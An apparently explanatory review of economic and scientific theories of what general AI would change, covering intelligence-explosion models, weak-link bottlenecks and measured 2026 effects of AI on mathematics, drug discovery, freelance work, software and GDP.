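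Current AI is much further from holding everything people know, because it lacks most tacit, local and private knowledge and does not get better at a job by doing it. Search cannot fully make up for facts missing from the weights. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand a field's terms and abbreviations before it can search well. Search can also miss connections between fields. A chemist's result might solve an engineer's problem, but nothing would prompt a model that has never learned the result to search for it.

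## Economic and scientific theories of what general AI would change

Several theories of what general AI would change start from the advantage of having all knowledge in one mind. Someone who knows only a chemist's result or only an engineer's problem cannot connect the two, whereas a model that had learned both might, though it could still fail to. The value of this advantage depends largely on the work that extra intelligence does not speed up.

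### Findings that nobody has read together

Suppose science consisted of a million findings, which would form about 500 billion pairs. A researcher who knew 10,000 findings, or 1%, could compare about 50 million pairs, or 0.01% of the total, because they would have to know both findings in a pair. A hundred researchers who each knew a different 1% would together know every finding, but 99% of the pairs would join findings known to different researchers. If a discovery required three findings, a single researcher could compare only one in a million of the possible combinations.

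In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago with no medical training, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which the blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow sharply in the cold. He got the idea by connecting two groups of medical papers that did not cite each other. One group reported that Raynaud's patients often had unusually thick blood, with platelets that clumped together too easily. The other reported that eating fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. Nobody seems to have suggested the treatment in print before. Three years later a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in the cold, though only in patients whose Raynaud's did not come from another disease.

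Swanson formed his hypothesis by reading existing papers, without new data, and a machine that had read every medical paper could apply his method to all of medicine. But it still took a trial to find out which patients the hypothesis was true for.

In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a theory of growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones, as plant breeders cross varieties. Ten ideas form 45 pairs, and if one pair in five yields something useful, they produce nine new ideas, for a total of 19. If researchers then try every new pair, the total rises to 44, then 199, then about 3,950, with the growth rate increasing each round. This can't last, because somebody has to test the pairs. Researchers who can test only 100 pairs a round gain at most 20 ideas a round, however many pairs remain untested. Weitzman concluded that people would not run out of possible ideas, but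 that their capacity to turn them into usable ones might limit growth.

General AI could change both halves of that model, since it would have access to every pair of ideas and could test some of them. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls asking Amodei two years earlier why language models, trained on so much human knowledge, were not connecting ideas from different fields to make discoveries. Patel writes that they now do this in mathematics and have produced hundreds of important results that way. Weitzman's bottleneck, the testing of ideas, has eased first in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply, whereas nobody can check a drug that way.

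### The burden of knowledge

People cope with the growth of knowledge by specialising. In a 2009 paper on the "burden of knowledge", the economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation of researchers inherits more knowledge than the last and has to learn much of it before adding anything. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower field, which makes them depend on colleagues for the rest. Jones found both responses in US patent records, where inventors were getting older before their first patent, switching fields less often and working in larger teams. In related work he found that the age at which people made great discoveries and inventions rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

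A general AI would avoid most of this. Educating 10,000 people for 20 years each takes 200,000 years of study in total, and the next generation has to start again. A developer can train a model once and then run 10,000 copies that all begin with everything it learned. Training the next model costs money again, but each copy can cover both medicine and law instead of specializing in one.

Researchers who trained under different teachers make different mistakes, so one can catch another's error, but 10,000 copies of an AI model share its mistakes. The copies would also lack much of the tacit and local knowledge that specialists pick up at work.

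### Copies and speed

An AI as good as one excellent researcher would matter much more if many copies of it could run at once. In *From AGI to ASI* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate how fast the number of copies could grow. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Together, these multiply effective computing power about 11-fold a year, which the researchers round down to 10. After a decade at that rate, developers could run 10 billion copies for each one running now, more than there are people on Earth.

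Spending may not keep growing like that, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone should cut the cost of a fixed piece of work at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Even if the best AI never improved, the work it can do now would become cheap, a prospect they call "cognitive industrialization".

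They also list frictions. If more capable models each need far more computing, greater efficiency won't produce more copies. In computer security, cheap AI could lead attackers and defenders to use ever more of it against each other. Developers may spend the new computing on research or on generating training data. Any mental work that still needs people would delay the rest, though this would also increase the pressure to automate it.

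The effect on research could still be large. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that only thousands of people work on frontier AI today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. Each AI copy might also do more work than a person. Patel, quoted by the economist Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, estimates that current AI works at about ten times human speed. At that speed, a copy running all 168 hours of the week would do about 42 times as much work as a person working 40 hours, though Patel puts the figure at roughly 50.

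More work does not necessarily produce better ideas, however. About 10,000 OpenAI agents working at once solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 working years for one person, but nobody has said how much worse 100 agents would have done. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam reviews experiments with larger and larger teams and finds that extra agents speed up the work but add less and less to a team's ability to solve harder problems.

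The effect of adding agents depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows as the square root of their number, but 1,024 times as many if it grows as their number to the power 0.1. Naam reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher, which corresponds to a power of about 0.1. The number of experiments is a crude measure of output, since the agents may have helped to design better ones, and every experiment also needs chips.

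### Good's argument in one equation

In 1965, Good expected an intelligence explosion because designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people, so it could design a better machine. The weakness in this argument is that each improvement might be smaller than the last, even though a better designer does produce better designs. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue.

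An equation from the economics of ideas makes this exact. Let *Q* be the quality of AI software and *R* the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of *Q* = *c* × *R*ᵃ/*Q*ᵇ,

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

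While people do the research, *R* does not depend on *Q*, and progress slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's quality doubles the research effort the same chips can supply, so *R* is proportional to *Q* and the growth rate is proportional to *Q*ᵃ⁻ᵇ. The growth rate rises if *a* is larger than *b* and falls toward zero if *b* is larger. The table shows the case in which *a* is 1 and the first doubling of quality takes a year.

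| How fast ideas get harder (*b*) | Each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling takes | First ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.41 times as long | 23 years | 75 years |

In the top row, quality becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same two outcomes, in which either growth decays to zero or capability becomes infinite in finite time, depending on a single parameter. No real system reaches infinity. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S well before that point, but nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

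Economists have measured how much harder new ideas have become to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains that if the number of researchers rises while growth stays flat, each researcher must be achieving less. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. DeLong (2018) quotes the study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the research effort behind this doubling had risen 18-fold since 1971, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year. DeLong objects to this measure, saying he has never heard anyone claim that the same real spending should keep producing the same percentage improvement.

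Under the equation, this result is compatible with an intelligence explosion. Steady growth of 35% a year with effort rising by 6.8% a year means that *b* is about a fifth of *a*. If chips had designed their own successors, and each doubling of transistors had doubled the design effort, progress would have accelerated sharply. The growing difficulty of finding ideas rules out an explosion only if it outpaces AI's improvement at finding them. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, frame this as whether the returns to software research are greater than one, which here means whether *a*/*b* is greater than one.

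The shakier assumption is that better software counts as more research effort on the same chips. AI research needs both thought and computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether one can replace the other. Cleverer researchers might need fewer experiments because they choose and design them better, or they might spend longer waiting for chips. The paper fitted two economic models to data from four leading AI companies. One suggested that thought can replace computing power, but the other, which allowed for the growing size of the best AI models, suggested that it can't.

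### Naam, Patel and the economists

These questions became less abstract in autumn 2026, after AI companies published figures on how much of their own research AI was doing. In September, Naam used OpenAI's internal data in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* to calculate that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself. OpenAI's models succeeded without help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could do with 80% reliability would take a person about 15 minutes, whereas coding benchmarks had suggested several hours. Naam expects AI to run its own improvement eventually, but he thinks a runaway loop would require a major conceptual breakthrough.

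The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view by looking at costs. In Noahpinion's summary of their argument, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the equation, this means that *b* is above zero, which makes an explosion less likely. As with Moore's law, though, the outcome depends on the size of *b* relative to *a*.

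Patel took the opposite view in November. He argues that in mathematics AI has become superhuman at persistent trial and error and at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, which is the work that AI research consists of. Mathematicians want understanding, so a machine that works through conjectures gives them only part of what they want, but AI companies mainly want a training recipe that works and seldom need to know why it does. Patel mentions an AI researcher who thinks that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

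Much of this disagreement is about the exponent *a*. Naam notes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers in Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, and that doubling research effort multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6 in a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. The experiments with teams of agents suggest far weaker returns, but they mostly measured agents working together on one hard problem. Returns may be much better on the thousands of small problems in AI research that separate agents can work on without talking to one another.

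Events have already weakened two of Naam's arguments. He saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating, but METR has since reported that scores for Anthropic's models were rising nearly twice as fast as before. OpenAI's agents had also become much better at longer research tasks by October. Neither result establishes that the loop sustains itself, because good new tools raise research effort only once. Growth then jumps, but if *b* is large enough, it falls back as ideas get harder to find. An acceleration that continued while computing and staff stayed the same would be stronger evidence, but companies keep adding both.

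Another objection is that a lack of data could slow AI progress. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that AI can generate endless practice material in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, but most work has no such check. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) addresses a critic's version of this objection, that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into tasks a model can practise on without gaming them. He replies that some measures of general ability are hard to game, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He adds that methods developed for one field tend to work in others, as the transformer architecture did after it was developed for translation. In a study he funded, better data also explained more of the progress in pre-training since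 2019 than better network designs did, mainly because machine learning researchers had found better ways to filter and generate text.

That last finding supports him on pre-training. It is weaker evidence about skills people learn on the job, and Patel himself observes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. His argument assumes that progress on measurable tasks will produce a learning method that fixes this. That has happened before with reasoning models, which began with school mathematics, but two or three examples are weak evidence for predicting a date.

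GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* comes closest to quantifying the uncertainty. In Karthik Tadepalli's model, AI takes over a growing share of research tasks and becomes cheaper to run on the tasks it already does. An explosion needs both to happen fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. He set the rates from recent data and ran the model many times with different plausible values, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. AI seemed to be taking over new tasks fast enough, but the rate at which it was becoming cheaper to run was borderline, and uncertainty about that rate mattered more than uncertainty about all the other parameters combined.

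### Weak links

Even a very capable AI could have modest effects if the economy depends on things that AI does not improve. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this possibility in 2017, using a model in which output requires many different tasks. The effect of AI depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, the least productive tasks limit total output.

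With an elasticity of 0.5 the sum is simple. Suppose AI multiplies the output of a share *s* of all tasks by *x*, while the output of the others stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

1/(*s*/*x* + 1 − *s*).

| Share of tasks AI improves | AI multiplies their output by 10 | By 100 | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

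If AI made productivity unlimited in half of all tasks, output would only double, and if it did so in 90% of tasks, output would rise tenfold. Increasing the improvement from a hundredfold to infinite adds almost nothing in the top row, whereas extending AI to more tasks adds a great deal. Computers have made arithmetic many millions of times cheaper since the 1950s, but national income has grown far less.

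The figures assume that nobody changes jobs. If everyone whose work AI takes over could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output would rise fourfold in the 50% case and a hundredfold in the 90% case. In practice, a translator who lost their job would need years to retrain as a surgeon, and some of the remaining tasks would not go faster with more people.

The elasticity is a judgement about the economy, and the predicted effect on output depends on it. If it is above 1, a machine that had unlimited capacity in half of all tasks would make output unlimited, because people would use more of what it produced. Economists who expect weak links point to complicated products, in which one bad part can ruin the rest.

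Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since applied the model to past automation and to AI, with machines gradually taking over research as well as production. In their calculations, growth accelerates slowly because the tasks that people still do hold back the others. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, doubts that this will persuade anyone who expects rapid change. In the model, new ideas raise productivity across all tasks, whereas real companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where improvements are most profitable. AI also improves research only indirectly in the model, by raising productivity and therefore output, which pays for more research. The model leaves out AI that improves AI directly, the case its critics care about.

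The weak-link model is strongest against claims about partial automation, even when the automation is impressive. It applies less to a general AI that could do every task, because any remaining weak link would have to come from the physical world or from people's wishes.

### Experiments, materials and time

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Research as a whole can go ten times as fast only if the steps that can't be sped up took no more than a tenth of the original time. Some fields meet that condition, but others clearly don't. Finding out whether a drug prevents broken hips over five years takes five years, and an apple breeder has to wait for the trees to fruit.

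Intelligence can remove some of the waiting. A cleverer researcher can pick the right drug first, run twenty trials at once, or find an early chemical sign that predicts the later result. But twenty trials need twenty groups of patients, and confirming that the early sign is reliable means waiting for the slow result at least once. Similarly, an AI that designed a better power station would still need copper, concrete, a site and permission to build it.

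Demand also has limits. If AI made excellent novels free, people would not read a hundred times as many, because reading takes time. For some services, people may also prefer a human simply because they are human, as with a priest or a chess opponent. People still watch humans play chess, although machines have been able to beat every human player for two decades.

### AI as a normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, focuses on institutions. It compares AI to electricity, a "normal" technology that changed almost everything but took decades to do it. The essay distinguishes between inventing new methods, making products, and the slower process in which people and organisations learn to use the products and rearrange their work around them. A company can release a better model every few months, but training, budgets,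 liability and law limit how quickly hospitals, courts and schools can change. These institutions adopt AI more slowly where mistakes would be more dangerous.

Factories are the standard example. When owners first bought electric motors, they often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the work.

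AI spreads more easily than electric motors did, since people can use it on computers and phones they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this makes AI quicker to try but doesn't make it quicker to reorganise a hospital around it. A harder problem for their view is that adoption need not be smooth. Noahpinion cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines suggesting that once a technology becomes worth adopting for a particular use, productivity in that use rises quickly. Many such jumps could add up to slow change if they come one at a time, but a general AI might become worth adopting in many industries at once. New companies can also organise around AI from the start, without having to replace older systems.

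Narayanan restated the view in a July 2026 lecture, which AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He now says it holds unless and until some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, occurs. He takes that possibility seriously, but does not think any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. This is a large concession, because it makes the forecast depend on the argument between Naam and Patel. His point about laboratories still holds, since even a superintelligent AI would need permission to prescribe drugs or run a railway, or would have to act without it.

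Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* contrasts explanations of why daily life has changed so little even though AI has become so capable. One is that frictions such as poor governance limit AI's benefits. A more radical one is that intelligence has diminishing returns, so a much smarter machine is only slightly more useful. Governments could produce large gains by changing rules and habits if the first explanation is right, but only small gains if the second is.

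### Wages when no task needs a person

In the weak-link model, people who do the tasks that AI has not improved become better off. When AI multiplies the output of half of all tasks by ten, the price of that output falls so far that those tasks earn only about 9% of income, and the other half earns the remaining 91%.

The economist Pascual Restrepo asked in 2025 what happens when computers can do every task. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. In his model, as computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may stay with people. From then on, a person's pay depends on the computing it would take to replace them. If the computing that does an hour of an accountant's work could earn $20 elsewhere, a firm has no reason to pay an accountant more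 than $20 an hour, unless its clients insist on a human.

Wages need not fall in this theory, but labour's share of income approaches zero because output grows with the stock of computers and outpaces wages. Suppose total income is 100 units, of which wages make up 60. If income rises to 10,000 units and wages double to 120, workers are twice as well off but receive only 1.2% of the total. Most of the gain goes to the people who own the computers, and how well everyone else lives depends on whether they own computers too, or on how governments tax the owners.

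## Measured effects of AI on research, work and the economy so far

Until recently, language models had made almost no discoveries, which was evidence against the theory that a mind with all human knowledge would make many. In his question to Amodei, Patel pointed out that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, a blog that the economist Tyler Cowen helps run, reported that Patel had received no good answers.

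AI has since made discoveries in mathematics at an unprecedented rate. So far, its effects on medicine, jobs and national income have been much smaller or much harder to separate from other causes.

### Why memorised knowledge might not be enough

Cowen joked in 2023 that the models had probably made such connections and people just hadn't asked them, but by 2025 he was less sure. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, saw a more basic problem. He argued in March 2025, Slashdot reported, that AI was only filling in gaps between existing facts, and that a breakthrough requires questioning the training data and asking things nobody expects.

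Gwern Branwen suggested that models, unlike people, can't learn from experience and do no background thinking. People often have ideas while their minds wander, and Branwen described a program that would imitate this daydreaming. It would repeatedly draw pairs of concepts from memory, use one model to look for a link that isn't obvious, and use another to discard worthless suggestions. Good ideas would go back into the memory and form new pairs. Most pairs lead nowhere, so this would be expensive. If examining a pair cost one cent and one pair in a million led to something valuable, each good idea would cost $10,000.

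### From finding proofs to writing them

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its model had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main archive of Erdős's problems, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions other people had already published. The executive who had made the claim deleted his post. The search was still useful, because Bloom's archive had listed the problems as open.

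In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt thought models could solve problems at about the level of a mathematics contest, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Four months later an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than that. According to The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, Litt called this the only interesting result AI had produced by itself so far. Human researchers adapted the technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

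In August an early version of OpenAI's Astra produced new results on ten open mathematics problems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* gives the total computing cost as about $2,000. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each.

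On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spaced, had been open since 1859. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The problem matters as a test because people had named it in advance, whereas sceptics could say of earlier results that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it.

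### What the counts measure

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down OpenAI's 372 results. The table combines the paper's percentages with the number of problems tried.

| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 4,000 tried |
|---|---|---|
| Fully solved | about 234 | 6% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | about 38 | 1% |
| No published result | about 3,630 | 91% |

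Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing, not counting failures. If each failure cost as much, the cost per result would be nearly eleven times higher, which is still less than a mathematician's salary for a few months. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether they were harder than the solved ones or just different.

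Forty-two per cent of the results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people can still translate the original question wrongly. This happened on Left to Solve, a website where volunteers point their AI agents at open problems. The site reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in late November. *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, from Tom's Guide, explains that some were valid proofs of incorrectly stated questions and many others concerned obscure sequences of whole numbers.

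Counts of solved problems therefore mean little without some measure of the problems' importance. OpenAI's results included 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) produced that ranking by having language models compare problems in pairs. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) instead measured human attention, ranking problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the 100 most-discussed problems were solved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Mentions measure fame better than importance, but this ranking does not depend on language models' judgments, and the jump it shows is far too large for the method to explain.

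AI doesn't seem to depend on counterexamples any more than people do. Some mathematicians had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding them, since a lucky search can be enough. Counterexamples make up 21% of OpenAI's results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

### One result: how fast computers can multiply matrices

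A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly when they train or run a neural network. Multiplying a grid with *a* and *b* above *c* and *d* by one with *e* and *f* above *g* and *h* gives a grid whose top right number is *af* + *bh*. Each of the four numbers in the answer takes two multiplications, so the method taught in school needs eight in total.

In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. He had reportedly set out to prove that this was impossible, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). His method multiplies sums, so that one product can help with several numbers in the answer. For example,

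*a*(*f* − *h*) + (*a* + *b*)*h* = *af* + *bh*,

and the product (*a* + *b*)*h* is also used for the top left number.

The saving grows with the size of the grid. One can divide a grid with 1,024 rows and columns into four equal blocks, then divide each block the same way, for ten levels in all. The school method then needs 8¹⁰ multiplications, about 1.07 billion, while Strassen's needs 7¹⁰, about 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

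Mathematicians describe the work for a grid with *n* rows as growing like *n* raised to an exponent. A lower exponent means less extra work as the grid gets bigger.

| Exponent | Work when *n* doubles | Where the exponent comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | School method |
| 2.81 | 7 times | Strassen, 1969 |
| 2.371 | 5.2 times | Best method by 2024 |
| 2.25 | 4.8 times | OpenAI, October 2026 |
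| 2 | 4 times | The limit many researchers expected |

The exponent can't be below 2, because the answer contains *n*² numbers and a computer has to produce them all. In November OpenAI's model proved that it can't be below 9/4, or 2.25, so the October method is the best possible by this measure. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the proof. The proof starts from the assumption that a faster method exists and shows that one could use it to keep shrinking a network that checks a list for repeated entries. A separate argument shows that such networks can't shrink below a certain size, so the faster method can't exist. *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Kasanmascheff) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove any limit above 2.

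The result settles a question that had been open for more than fifty years, but it won't make computers faster. The exponent describes how the work grows as grids become extremely large, and methods with very low exponents require so much extra work that they are slower than simpler ones at practical sizes. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected uses to follow once people, or AI models, understood and applied the ideas.

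### Was knowledge or reasoning missing?

Many of the new proofs combine things that different people already knew, as Patel expected. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, replacing a geometric shape with an object from another branch of mathematics. He found that OpenAI's model had used it in two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart". According to the model's own description, its October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis made two existing methods compatible. Even that weaker version was a large advance. There are about 2 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error in predicting that number to about 10²¹, and the full hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹².

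AI can also spare people the years of study a field normally demands. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* describes how Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist, named two open problems in an interview. A few days later, a doctoral student in computational biology sent him GPT-5.6 Sol's solution to one of them.

But a lack of knowledge can't be the main reason that models made no discoveries in 2023. They had already trained on much of the same literature, yet they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning. Newer models also remember more facts, so nobody can fully separate the effects of better reasoning and more knowledge. Still, a 2023 model given every relevant paper could not have written the 199-page proof of that weaker Riemann result.

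Cowen's joke was partly right, because OpenAI did have to ask. It prompted the model to solve each problem even if it was listed as open. Three years earlier, asking would not have been enough. The results also weaken half of Branwen's explanation, since a model that solves a famous problem from one prompt doesn't need to learn from long experience first.

The other half, about background thinking, is still open. Patel imagined a person who would notice a cure without anyone asking for it, whereas mathematicians had stated most of these problems in advance, often decades ago. If people supply the problems, neither the 372 results nor ten times as many would show that a model notices things on its own. Wolf could make a similar point, because he cared most about unexpected questions.

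Mathematicians also disagree about how much a solved problem is worth. *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, in The Indian Express, reports that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, argued in a Caltech lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that further "blind optimization" of it now harms the field. Twenty-eight Fields medallists had warned in September that AI companies risked closing lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. The matrix result is a partial counterexample, because people were learning from the machine's work within weeks. Maier reports that Rafael Pass soon found an independent proof of the October bound, and that three other researchers extended it to every number system and showed that this kind of argument could go no lower. People may not manage this for hundreds of results at once.

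### Where experiments decide

Patel's example was a medical cure, and medicine has changed much less. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein involved in lung scarring and to design a drug, rentosertib, that blocks it. The company took about 18 months to go from starting the search to choosing a molecule, which normally takes several years. In a trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. Both groups were small, with fewer than 20 patients each.

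On 9 September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test regulators normally require before approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls it the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. The project would then have taken about ten years, so even an AI that finished the first 18 months of work instantly would have shortened it by only about 15%.

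Using AI to choose better drug candidates could matter more than using it to develop them faster. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients, so companies test about ten for each one approved. If AI doubled the success rate, they would need to test only five. Rentosertib's progress isn't enough to tell whether AI is raising the success rate, because a single drug could reach Phase 3 by luck. Measuring the effect will require waiting for trials of many drugs to finish.

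Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* places the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive. Pure mathematics and theoretical computer science are at the deductive end, where an argument can settle a question. Physics is closer to the inductive end, because physicists need experiments to choose between consistent theories. One OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, at least 20 times as many as Leech and colleagues estimate for a typical mathematical result, without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That was a single attempt at one of the hardest problems in physics, so it shows little about easier ones. Even if it had succeeded, physicists would still have needed to test the theory.

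### Paid projects

In June 2025 Patel argued that large companies were failing to use AI because it was hard to get normal humanlike work out of the models, not because their managers were stodgy (quoted in New Savanna's *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs*, 2025). The best measurement of this difficulty is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer did, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

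The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

An example with invented prices shows why that rise matters to a client. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, and running an agent and checking its work costs $60. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the client hires the freelancer whenever it fails, trying the agent first saves on average

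600*p* − 60

dollars. At 2.5% the client loses $45 per project, and at 41.3% the client saves about $188. Using the agent becomes worthwhile once it succeeds more than 10% of the time, so demand could grow suddenly although the technology improves steadily.

The index is less informative about whole jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and every project starts from a fresh set of instructions. The index therefore does not capture the advantage of an employee who understands a company's unwritten preferences after two years. It also measures what agents can do, not how many clients have begun to use them.

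### Code and finished software

AI has had more time to affect programming than any other kind of ordinary work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise.

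This is good evidence that programmers can produce far more accepted code. It is weaker evidence about how much useful work they did, because pull requests have no fixed size, and programmers who must double how many they submit can split their work into smaller ones. A company that issues such an order may also differ from others, perhaps because its managers already expected AI to work well there.

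Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that most of the gain disappeared at later stages of software production. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. In the weak-link model with an elasticity of 0.5, a 180% rise in coding would raise releases by 30% if coding made up about 36% of the work of producing a release.

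A more favourable explanation is that each release may have improved, or that companies may be writing more programs for internal use, which nobody outside downloads. Downloads also depend on how much software people want. The three researchers' figures can't show how much users gained from the extra code, but they show that counting code greatly overstates the number of new products.

### National income and jobs

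The largest measured effect on the US economy comes from building AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that the construction of data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The gain was about 0.6% when he included extra spending by shareholders made richer by the stock market boom. The 0.3% is small compared with what companies are spending because GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company pays $100 million for a data centre and $70 million of that buys imported equipment, only $30 million counts towards GDP.

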